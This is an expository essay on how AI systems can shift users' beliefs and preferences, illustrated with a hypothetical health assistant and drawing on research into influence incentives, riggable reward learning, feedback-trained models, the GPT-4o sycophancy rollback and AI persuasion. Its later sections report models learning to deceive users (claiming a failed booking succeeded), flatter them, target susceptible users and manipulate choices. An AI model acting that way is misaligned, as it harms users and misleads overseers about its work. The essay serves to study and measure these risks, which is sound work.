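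New information can sometimes change a fundamental preference. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of a loved one and loses all taste for company. The letter changes the person without showing that parties are a worse way of getting something they want. In the same way, the health assistant's user might read about another patient's last months and stop wanting to know about their own illness. The company therefore can't infer that a change is derived just because the user received news shortly before it.

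### Properties that begin or cease to matter

A person's desires may change because they begin to care about a different aspect of their options. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, give the example of a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. Philosophers call this kind of upheaval a transformative experience. The crash probably taught him little about charities. On their account, he already knew that charities help people, and after the crash this began to motivate him. Dietrich and List call a property that motivates someone "motivationally salient". In later work they describe such properties as reasons, and the approach has become known as reason-based.

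In the model, each option has a position on several dimensions, and each position has a value to the person. The option's utility is the sum of its values on the salient dimensions only:

u(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ), adding up over the salient dimensions j.

Dietrich and List derive this formula from two conditions. The first is that a person is indifferent between options that don't differ on any salient dimension. The second is, roughly, that if a newly salient dimension changes someone's preference between two options, the options must differ on that dimension. When at least three dimensions can affect the person's preferences, the conditions hold if and only if the formula does.

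The model explains some changes more naturally than new information does, because properties can stop mattering to people as well as start, whereas people rarely unlearn what they know. Someone who grows rich may stop caring about product features that mattered when they were poor, without having forgotten anything about poverty.

Suppose that, for the health assistant, a candid answer is worth 2 for its usefulness (0.5 × 4) and −1.15 for the distress it causes. The user could have any of four gaps, depending on whether usefulness, distress, both or neither is salient.

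| What is salient to the user | Gap | Chance of choosing candour |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and distress | 0.85 | 70% |
| Usefulness only | 2.00 | 88% |
| Distress only | −1.15 | 24% |
| Neither | 0 | 50% |

None of them is −0.40. Dimensions can become salient or stop being salient, but their values stay fixed, so the model can't represent a user who values help at 1.5 instead of 4. It needs another dimension to fit the June figure. Perhaps the user has always known that candid answers make them short-tempered with their partner, and by June this has begun to matter to them. If this new dimension has a value of −1.25, the gap becomes −0.40.

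So the model can be proved wrong, but only if the company lists the relevant properties in advance. Otherwise the company could add a property whenever the numbers didn't fit, and the model would be compatible with any result. Dietrich and List also deliberately leave open why a property becomes salient.

Strohmaier and Messerli object that the model doesn't really cover fundamental change, because its fixed values work like deeper preferences that determine the visible ones. They imagine a student whose underlying preferences always rank a course lower for its mathematics. No change in what is salient to her could make her choose a course for its mathematics, though people do sometimes change in that way.

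### One changed preference forces others to change

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asked instead what should happen to a person's other preferences when one of them changes. Grüne-Yanoff illustrates the problem with a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and therefore Afghan to Chinese. After trying the menus, the diner comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If nothing else changes, their preferences are circular. They can restore consistency by moving Afghan to the bottom or Chinese to the top, either of which changes one further preference. They can also reverse the whole order, which changes two.

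Hansson's rule is to adopt a consistent ranking that changes as few of the old pairwise preferences as possible. This excludes the complete reversal but leaves the other rankings tied, although the diner can break such ties by deciding in advance which preferences to give up first. Grüne-Yanoff defends the rule by arguing that revising preferences takes effort, that old preferences preserve conclusions whose reasons one may have forgotten, and that long-term plans need stable preferences. He criticises Bradley's model for offering no way to choose among the three rankings.

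The rule does not apply when there is a reason to change more. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants had similar food because both employed a Pakistani chef, someone who came to prefer the Chinese restaurant to one of them would have a reason to prefer it to the other too.

The same problem arises in preference models, and training does not necessarily solve it in Hansson's way. Suppose that in January the candid answer scores 0.85, a gentle summary 0.40 and a soothing answer 0. The company then trains the model on new comparisons between only the candid and soothing answers. If each answer has its own adjustable score, every training step moves those two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions. When the candid answer has fallen 0.40 below the soothing one, their scores are 0.225 and 0.625, and the gentle summary is still at 0.40. The whole ranking is now reversed, although the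 user's new comparisons covered only one pair. In a real preference model, answers share most of the parameters, so the summary's score would move too, in a direction that is hard to predict. The company should ask the user about the gentle summary before relying on its new rank.

Hansson's approach doesn't explain why the first change happened. Strohmaier and Messerli try to explain such changes with the example of two medical students who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both see a patient die, and neither learns anything new about medicine, but only one switches to physics. They suggest that people differ in how committed they are to a preference, meaning how intense an experience it takes to change it. Commitment is separate from strength. Someone can be passionately in love for only a week, while almost everyone's mild preference for $1,010 over $1,000 will last for the rest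 of their lives.

If this is right, the size of the user's January gap is weak evidence of how easily their preference might change. But calling the user weakly committed explains the change only if the company can measure commitment before the change happens.

### What choices alone cannot show

In ordinary choices, a change of belief and a change of want would both lead the user to choose candour 40% of the time, but the company can tell them apart by stating how likely candour is to help. Suppose it presents a case in which a candid answer has a stated 50% chance of helping. If only the user's belief had changed, the gap returns to 0.85 and they choose candour 70% of the time. If help had become worth less to them, the gap stays at −0.40 and they choose it 40% of the time. Over 50 such choices, chance would typically shift the observed share by about 7 points, so a 30-point difference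 should be visible.

Another possible explanation is that candid answers have become more distressing. If c rose from 1.15 to 2.40, the June gap would again be −0.40, and stating a probability of 50% would not change it. To distinguish this from a fall in v, the company needs choices at a second stated probability, such as certainty.

| What changed by June | Gap with no probability stated | Gap at a stated 50% | Gap if candour is certain to help | Break-even probability |
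|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: p fell to 0.1875 | −0.40 | 0.85 | 2.85 | 29% |
| Value of help: v fell to 1.5 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.35 | 77% |
| Distress: c rose to 2.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 1.60 | 60% |

The break-even probability, c divided by v, is the chance of help at which the user is indifferent between the answers. It is often a better measure than the gaps, because gaps also shrink when people choose less consistently. If distraction halved all of a user's gaps, the break-even probability would stay the same.

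Even these questions would not distinguish the rise in distress from the newly salient effect on the user's partner, worth −1.25, because both subtract the same amount whatever the chance of help. To tell them apart, the company would have to vary the effect on the partner, perhaps by asking about an answer that arrives while the partner is away.

The method also relies on the user accepting the stated probability. If they treat 50% as 40%, the gap in the belief case is 0.45 rather than 0.85. The gap would also be 0.45 if they accepted the 50% but v had fallen to 3.2. The company should therefore ask the user afterwards what chance they had in mind. It should also tell the user when a case is invented, since a false claim about their own condition could change the beliefs it is trying to measure.

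Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide an explanation of behaviour into what the person wants and a decision procedure that turns wants into actions. A user who always picks the soothing answer might want soothing answers and choose well, want candid ones and reliably choose the opposite, or want neither and follow a fixed habit. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any set of wants can be paired with a decision procedure that produces exactly the observed behaviour, even if we know what the person would do in every possible situation.

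They show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. The three explanations above, applied to everything a person does, are all nearly as short as any explanation could be. A realistic account of someone's wants and typical mistakes is probably longer, because it contains information that the behaviour alone doesn't determine.

The result also applies to the questions about stated probabilities, because the user's answers to them are behaviour too. If candid choices return to 70% when the stated probability is 50%, the user may have changed only their belief, but they may also be giving the answer they think fits that probability. The table separates the explanations only if the user accepts the stated probabilities and weighs help against distress in roughly the way the formula assumes. People make assumptions like these about one another all the time, and many of them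 are probably right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the record of choices.

To tell these changes apart, a preference model would therefore need more than pairs of answers. It would also need choices at several stated probabilities and the user's own estimates, collected when they make their choices, of how likely candour is to help. The company could also take the chance of help out of the question by asking about outcomes directly, for instance whether the user would rather know exactly what is wrong or have a calm week. Stated reasons would be useful too, though those given by participants in the kidney study didn't always match their choices. With these data, the company could estimate p, v and c separately instead of fitting a single score. When the symptoms worsened in July, it could then raise p and leave v unchanged. It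 should also record the dates of the user's appointments and of their conversations with the assistant, so that it can check what came before each change.

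## Working out whether the system caused the change

Suppose the company has ruled out noise and found that the user now values calm more than knowledge. The assistant may not be the cause, because people's attitudes to bad news also change as they get used to a diagnosis or watch a friend go through treatment. The assistant influenced the user's preferences only if they developed differently than they would have without it. The company can't observe that alternative, so it has to estimate it.

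### A model in which the person can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence formally. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a system that acts repeatedly. At each step the world is in some state and the system takes an action, which earns a reward and affects the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The ordinary model has a single, fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a state of the person, θ, and a separate reward function for each such state. It has five parts:

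⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the outside world, Θ the set of states of the person, and A the set of actions the system can take. T gives the probability of the next state of the world and the person, given their current states and the action. R_θ is the reward function of a person in state θ. The system's actions can therefore change the person who evaluates them. For the health assistant, the actions are candid and soothing answers, and θ might be "wants to know" or "wants calm".

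The state θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including beliefs and moods. A user who has only learned that their condition is mild also moves to a new θ, so the model doesn't separate new information from a change in what the user wants.

Let π₀ be the policy of always doing nothing. The person's natural evolution is the probability distribution over sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … when the system follows π₀. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

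P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

A training objective creates an influence incentive if all the policies that maximise it influence the person's preferences. If at least one of those policies lets the preferences change as they would have without the system, there is no incentive, although training might still produce another optimal policy that influences them.

On these definitions, a system can influence someone whose preferences stay the same. If a user would have come to prefer soothing answers on their own and the assistant keeps them preferring candour, the assistant has influenced them. The definitions also don't require the system to gain anything from the change. The January scores don't reward the health assistant for frightening its user, but there is still an influence incentive if every best policy under those scores gives candid answers and those answers frighten the user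 out of wanting to know. Earlier definitions mostly treated such a change as an accidental side effect. Carroll and colleagues count it as the result of an incentive because successful training leads to the change whether or not the system gains from it.

### The conspiracy example

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing turns him back. His rewards depend on his state:

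| Bob's state | Reward for doing nothing | Reward for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| As he was | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose training maximises the sum of the rewards Bob feels at each moment. Recommender systems trained on clicks over a long period do roughly this, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. The original Bob gives the first exposure a reward of −100, and the conspiracy theorist he becomes gives each later one a reward of 100. Over H steps, constant exposure totals 100(H − 1) − 100, while doing nothing totals 10H. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so doing nothing is better. With three steps they are 100 and 30, and with three or more the best policy always shows Bob the theories.

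One could object that the −100 is unrealistic. If the original Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should dread a lifetime of it more than a week, so his penalty should grow with the number of steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own numbers to protect his way of life, the original Bob could raise his again, and the exchange would never end.

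The sum also treats a point of reward as worth the same to both Bobs, so the best policy can repeatedly take an action that the person would reject in either state. In another of their examples, the person prefers in both states that the system do nothing. In the original state, the reward is 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing the person. In the changed state, the rewards are 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing throughout earns 15, while the best policy, influencing the person twice and then doing nothing, earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

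An influence incentive isn't proof of harm. The numbers in Bob's table also fit an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired woman to exercise against her wishes. Afterwards, she is energetic and wants more nudges. Many people would find that influence easier to accept, though the mathematics is identical.

### Long and short horizons

The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about long horizons that covers only cases with finitely many states and no randomness. The person has two possible states, and the system can move them from the first to the second but never back. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward by changing the person than by leaving them unchanged, then for any long enough horizon, every policy that maximises the sum of felt rewards changes the person.

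This is because changing the person causes a one-off loss, while the gain accumulates for as long as the system runs, so even a small advantage can eventually outweigh the loss. Suppose that users who want soothing answers rate their conversations at 0.65 on average, and users who want candour rate theirs at 0.60, perhaps because candid answers are harder to get right. If the system loses a total of 2 rating points while changing a user from wanting candour to wanting soothing answers, it recovers them after 40 conversations. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be in any particular case, and it applies to the best policies, which actual training may not find.

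A company might respond by shortening the horizon. This prevents some kinds of influence, since a system can't learn a ten-step plan from five-step episodes. It also leaves the system less time to make up the reward it loses while causing the change. But a short horizon can also exclude the later losses from influence. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 at every step, while influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on.

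| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 6 steps creates the incentive, and lengthening it from 15 to 16 removes it.

Clickbait is a more familiar case in which influencing the reader is the best choice at the shortest horizon. A recommender can show a reader ordinary news, which counts as doing nothing here, or headlines that promise more than the articles deliver. Clickbait attracts more clicks at first but leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations. In an invented example, the system earns 5 for showing a trusting reader news and 8 for clickbait, but with a disillusioned reader it earns 1 for news and 0 for clickbait. With a one-step horizon, the system shows a trusting reader clickbait. With a two-step horizon, it starts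 with news, because news followed by clickbait earns 13, while clickbait followed by news earns 9.

It still shows clickbait at the last step, because there are no later rewards to lose. A system that makes a new two-step plan at every step avoids this and keeps showing news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. They also warn that a longer horizon could let a recommender learn to addict people to it, which a one-step system could not plan to do.

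It isn't always clear how long a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender picks videos one at a time, choosing whichever it predicts will lead to the most watching over the rest of the session. The company then retrains the predictor on data from this recommender and uses the new predictions to pick videos. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same policy as explicit training over a long horizon. Real predictions are noisy and real users change, so a deployed system may never reach that policy. But the health company shouldn't assume that its assistant has a short horizon just because answers are scored one at a time. If the score predicts whether the user will still be a customer next month, the horizon is at least a month.

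### Learners that can steer what they learn

Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions are known. The health company has to learn them, so an assistant can also earn a high score by steering the learning towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, even if the user's actual preferences stay the same.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while acting on it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The paper assumes that banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1.

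A learning process is riggable if the learner's choice of policy affects which reward function it should expect to end up with, on average over what it might observe. Otherwise it is unriggable. A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment and learning consists of discovering those facts. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each reward function R in each possible environment μ, such that

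P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history),

where Σ adds up over the environments and the history is everything the learner has done and observed. The child's case can be of any kind, depending on what the parents would say:

- If the parents agree but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of "banker" is 50% whomever the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent settles the answer.
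- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask.

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule, so that it earns the reward if its side loses. The chance of being rewarded for a white win remains 50%, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to reverse the rule.

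A riggable learner can even choose an option that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right.

| Whom the child asks | By the banker's reward function | By the doctor's reward function | Reward the learner counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 | 1 |

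Asking the father scores 1 point higher in both middle columns. But the learner judges each option by the reward function that option leads it to adopt, so it compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads the best policy to make one.

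In one experiment, an agent trained in a small simulated grid could collect money or a stethoscope, with or without visiting a parent first. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent asked her before taking the money, although it would have earned more by going straight to the money. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it avoided asking either. This left it with an even mixture of the two reward functions, under which taking the money had an expected value of 4.9. Under the doctor reward function, taking the money was worth −0.1, while collecting the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

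A health assistant could bias its own retraining by choosing when to ask the user which answers they prefer. Suppose the user picks soothing answers just after a frightening test result and candid ones on an ordinary day. If soothing answers are easier to get right, an assistant that earns reward both before and after retraining earns more by asking after test results. The new preference model then shows a shift towards soothing answers, even though the user's preferences in each situation haven't changed. An assistant trained only against fixed January scores would gain nothing from this, since its reward doesn't depend on the retrained June model.

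Armstrong and colleagues propose using a counterfactual to make learning uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward function that people will write down and put in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent could write its own instead. If the instruction refers to what people would have written had they never turned the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. For the health company, this would mean learning the preferences that the user would have had, or would have reported, without the assistant, but those are difficult to find out. Armstrong and colleagues also expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, and a company modifies its process each time it retrains on new judgements.

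### Estimating the assistant's share

An incentive gives the company a reason to look for influence, but it doesn't show that any occurred. To measure influence, the company needs people who resemble its users and don't have the assistant. Suppose it puts the same comparisons to both groups in January and June, with these results:

| Group | Chose candour in January | Chose candour in June | Change |
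|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable people without the assistant | 70% | 62% | −8 points |
| Users of the assistant | 70% | 40% | −30 points |

The comparison group stands in for the users' natural evolution. If the users would have fallen to 62% anyway, the assistant accounts for the remaining difference:

(70 − 40) − (70 − 62) = 22 points.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Its main assumption is that, without the assistant, the users would have changed by as much as the comparison group did. This could easily be false. People may start using a health assistant because they have just had worrying news, and might have moved towards soothing answers even without it. If they would have fallen by 20 points anyway, the assistant accounts for only 10 of the 30 points. The company can check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate before January, but even if they were,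 they might have diverged later without the assistant.

A better method is to decide at random which applicants receive the assistant in January and which wait until June. The two groups should then be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. The company has to follow up everyone it assigned, including those who stop using the assistant. If the most frightened users leave and the company surveys only those who remain, the estimate will probably be too low.

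The comparison group also has to be free of the assistant's influence. If users repeat its answers to relatives on the waiting list, part of the 8-point fall comes from the assistant, and 22 points is an underestimate of its effect.

When the groups start at different levels, the result also depends on the scale used to measure the change. Suppose the comparison group had fallen from 90% to 82%. That is again 8 points, so the same subtraction attributes 22 points to the assistant. But measured in the score gaps that the preference model uses, the fall is 0.68. An equal fall would take the users from 70% to about 54%, leaving only 14 points to attribute to the assistant. Groups that start at the same level, as in the table, avoid this problem.

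The 22-point figure also has sampling error. If 400 people in each group answered one comparison in each month, and their January and June answers were independent, the range would be roughly 13 to 31 points.

The estimate is an average, so it doesn't show how the assistant affected any particular user. The assistant might have moved every user's figure by 22 points, or it might have moved 44% of users' figures by 50 points and had no effect on the rest. In the second case, the user whose figure fell from 70% to 40% could be in either group. The estimate also doesn't show how the assistant changed people. It would include both the effect of accurate news that a condition is mild and the effect of months of alarming answers.

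### What counts as "without the assistant"

The calculation is simple, but the right baseline isn't obvious. If the health assistant never answered, its users would ask a doctor, a search engine or a rival assistant instead, so the 62% measures how people change under the influence of those sources. If most people in the comparison group use a rival assistant that also frightens them, the company's assistant could show almost no influence by this measure even though it frightens its users about as much as the rival does.

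Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the policy of doing nothing can be hard to define in practice. In the clickbait example, they count showing news as doing nothing because a recommender based on readers' votes would probably show news by default, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

The choice of baseline determines which effect is measured. Suppose the company gives a third group a version of the assistant that chooses between candid and soothing answers at random, and this group's figure falls from 70% to 55%. Then 7 of the 22 points come from having an assistant of this kind at all, and the other 15 come from how the trained assistant chooses its answers. The company could reduce the 15 points by retraining the assistant, but perhaps could not reduce the 7 that way.

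An untouched comparison group may also disappear. Once nearly everyone uses some assistant, the people who don't are probably unusual, and their preferences reflect a world that assistants have already changed. The company should set up the comparison before it launches the product widely, because it can't recreate the group afterwards.

### Forecasting influence in simulated users

A comparison group measures influence only after it has happened. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict it before a company deploys a new recommender. Their ideal baseline is a user who can see and consider all the available content and so controls how their own preferences develop. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they substitute a recommender that shows items at random. Random items still affect people,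 but the recommender can't steer them in any particular direction.

Their method begins with records of which items past recommenders offered and which ones users chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. The researchers train it much as a company fits a preference model, with an assumed rule linking preferences to choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it offer some items, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and estimate the preferences again. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of possible futures for each user.

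The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the true preferences. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and all the users started near the same point. Users whose preferences lay in either of two regions of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more engagement from them. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards one of these regions. A recommender trained over a long horizon concentrated them in the other region. A one-step recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

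The researchers measured the shift by scoring the items users chose according to three sets of preferences: those the users had developed, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | By developed preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
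| Long-horizon, trained to limit shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scores best when judged by the preferences it helped to create and worst by the other two measures. The difference between the first and last columns, which serves as a measure of influence, is 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender, 3.70 for the one-step recommender and 0.71 for the one trained to limit shifts. The recommender trained to limit shifts got somewhat less engagement because its training objective also rewarded items that suited users' starting preferences and the preferences they would have under random recommendations.

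These figures use the true preferences, which a real company wouldn't have. When the researchers estimated them with the neural network, the long-horizon recommender still scored worse overall than the one trained to limit shifts. But the long-horizon recommender's measured influence was only 3.53, less than half the true 8.58. One possible reason is that the network had learned from users of other recommenders, few of whom had changed so much. A company could probably use such a forecast to choose between two versions of an assistant, but it shouldn't rely on it to estimate how much either would change people.

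Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would benefit from shifting preferences, which means the results don't show how common such shifts are in practice. Real users are more complicated, since what they want also depends on their beliefs about the world. And the method has to assume how preferences produce choices, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't establish this.

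The health company could still use a similar method if its records were varied enough. If the assistant has nearly always given candid answers, the records contain little evidence of how users change when they receive soothing ones. The company could gather some of that evidence by choosing at random between candid and soothing answers in a small share of cases where either would be medically safe.

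## What happens when systems are trained on the feedback of people they influence

The company that makes the health assistant may want to train the next version on users' feedback. That version could then learn to win approval instead of helping, and talking to it could change what users believe or want. The company would then train the following version on feedback from those changed users. Each step needs its own evidence, because one can happen without the others. For example, a user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up without any change in what they want.

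### Learning to win approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each of four settings, they started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and give its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model to make approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, let it talk to simulated users again, and repeated the cycle.

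| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Backing a harmful habit that the user wanted to indulge | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Hiding a failed booking, which the user couldn't see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step | The user's going ahead, which put them in a good mood for later ratings | To leave out the risks |
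| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree more strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful conduct appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too. In the booking and advice settings, the model also learned to influence the simulated users' choices, though Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting was unrealistic.

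At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad conduct. In the emotional-support setting, the researchers then reduced the share who did so to as little as 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while still giving everyone else sound advice. This happened even when the background information did not describe them as gullible.

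Invented numbers show why training favours such targeting. Suppose a harmful answer wins approval from 90% of susceptible users and 10% of the others, while a sound answer wins it from 30% and 80%. If 2% of users are susceptible, the overall approval rates are:

| Policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Sound answers for everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful answers for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful answers for susceptible users only | 80.2% |

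Targeting raises the average by only 1.2 points, which a company could easily overlook, although approval among susceptible users has tripled.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect in the emotional-support setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking setting, the model trained with this filter stopped falsely claiming success and still steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy) often showed no change after the harmful training. With the safety examples added, the model scored better on these tests but behaved about as badly with susceptible users.

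The experiments show that training can lead a model to behave badly when some users reward bad behavior, even if the model behaved well at first. They don't show how common this is, because the researchers picked settings in which they expected bad behavior to win approval. They also don't settle whether longer horizons, which can create incentives to influence users, make the problem worse. Training over as many as ten steps produced no clear increase in harm, but it was too unstable to be a fair test.

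Later work with real users' feedback found milder versions of the same thing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an assistant trained partly to attract "Love" reactions. Messages that had earned these reactions often ended with an affectionate goodbye, so the assistant learned to say goodbye more often. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% under moderate training and 2.8% under aggressive training, and the aggressively trained version sometimes repeated the word many times.

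*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. Users also tended to rate the final answer rather than an early clarifying question, so a model of their ratings gave long answers higher scores than questions. The paper did not train directly on predicted ratings and used them only as one score among several for ranking candidate answers. This bias could matter a great deal for the health assistant, since asking where a pain is may be more useful than giving a long reassuring answer.

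### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

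A new signal can reverse a system's behaviour without being the largest part of its reward. Suppose the health assistant's main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a soothing one, while predicted user approval scores the soothing answer 1.5 points higher. If approval has a weight of 30% and the main signal 70%, the candid answer earns 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 points more reward. The soothing answer earns more once approval's weight exceeds 40%.

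OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. The company had compared the new version with the old one on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well, which it later called the wrong decision. Since the company had also trained the model on thumbs ratings, good ratings in the comparison were weak evidence that training on them was safe.

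By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, test for sycophancy before release, and take hands-on testing more seriously even when quantitative results are good.

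The episode, at a company with about 500 million weekly users, is good evidence that a system can learn to please people in ways its maker didn't intend. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI said only that they had probably amplified the shift and published no estimate of how much each part of the update contributed. Neither account measured whether the update changed anyone's beliefs or preferences. Long-term satisfaction would not be a neutral target either, since a system can also raise it by changing what satisfies people, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

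### Measuring people before and after

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on the effect of conversations with AI. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a randomly assigned AI system or human persuader, and then rated it again. The effects below are differences from a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

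The AI systems outdid every group of people they faced, including champion debaters with paid time to prepare and professional canvassers. The researchers invited the participants back in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals again. Among them, the effects were:

| Persuader | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
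| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up analysis. Still, the remaining effect suggests that people weren't just saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to donate to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7p more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either conversation.

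It's less clear whether anyone's preferences changed in the sense that matters for the health assistant. Agreement with a policy combines beliefs about what the policy would do with wants about what should happen, and the AI seems to have persuaded people mainly by changing their beliefs. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human writer, it made about 12 and persuaded no better than the coached debaters. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing false claims. Many of the attitude changes therefore probably derived from new beliefs, some of them false, but the experiments didn't measure those beliefs separately.

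Hackenburg and colleagues cite other experiments in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences, talked people into or out of conspiracy beliefs, and influenced what they bought. So there is evidence that chatbots can change beliefs, choices and some preferences, at least in the short term. None of this evidence directly shows how months of use affect a fundamental preference, such as caring more about calm than about knowledge.

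These experiments also differ from ordinary use in ways that could make the measured effects larger or smaller. The AI had instructions to persuade, and participants were paid to read what it wrote, which probably made the effects larger. But most people in the policy experiments discussed a given proposal only briefly, while someone with a chronic illness might return to the same question every week.

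Even influence that fades can build up if people keep coming back. In an invented example, one conversation a month moves a user 3 points towards soothing answers, and 80% of any shift survives until the next month. After many months, the shift just after each conversation approaches 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15 points. If the user then stopped, about 1.6 points would remain ten months later, compared with 0.3 ten months after a single conversation. This assumes the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which may well be false if the assistant repeats itself. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work.

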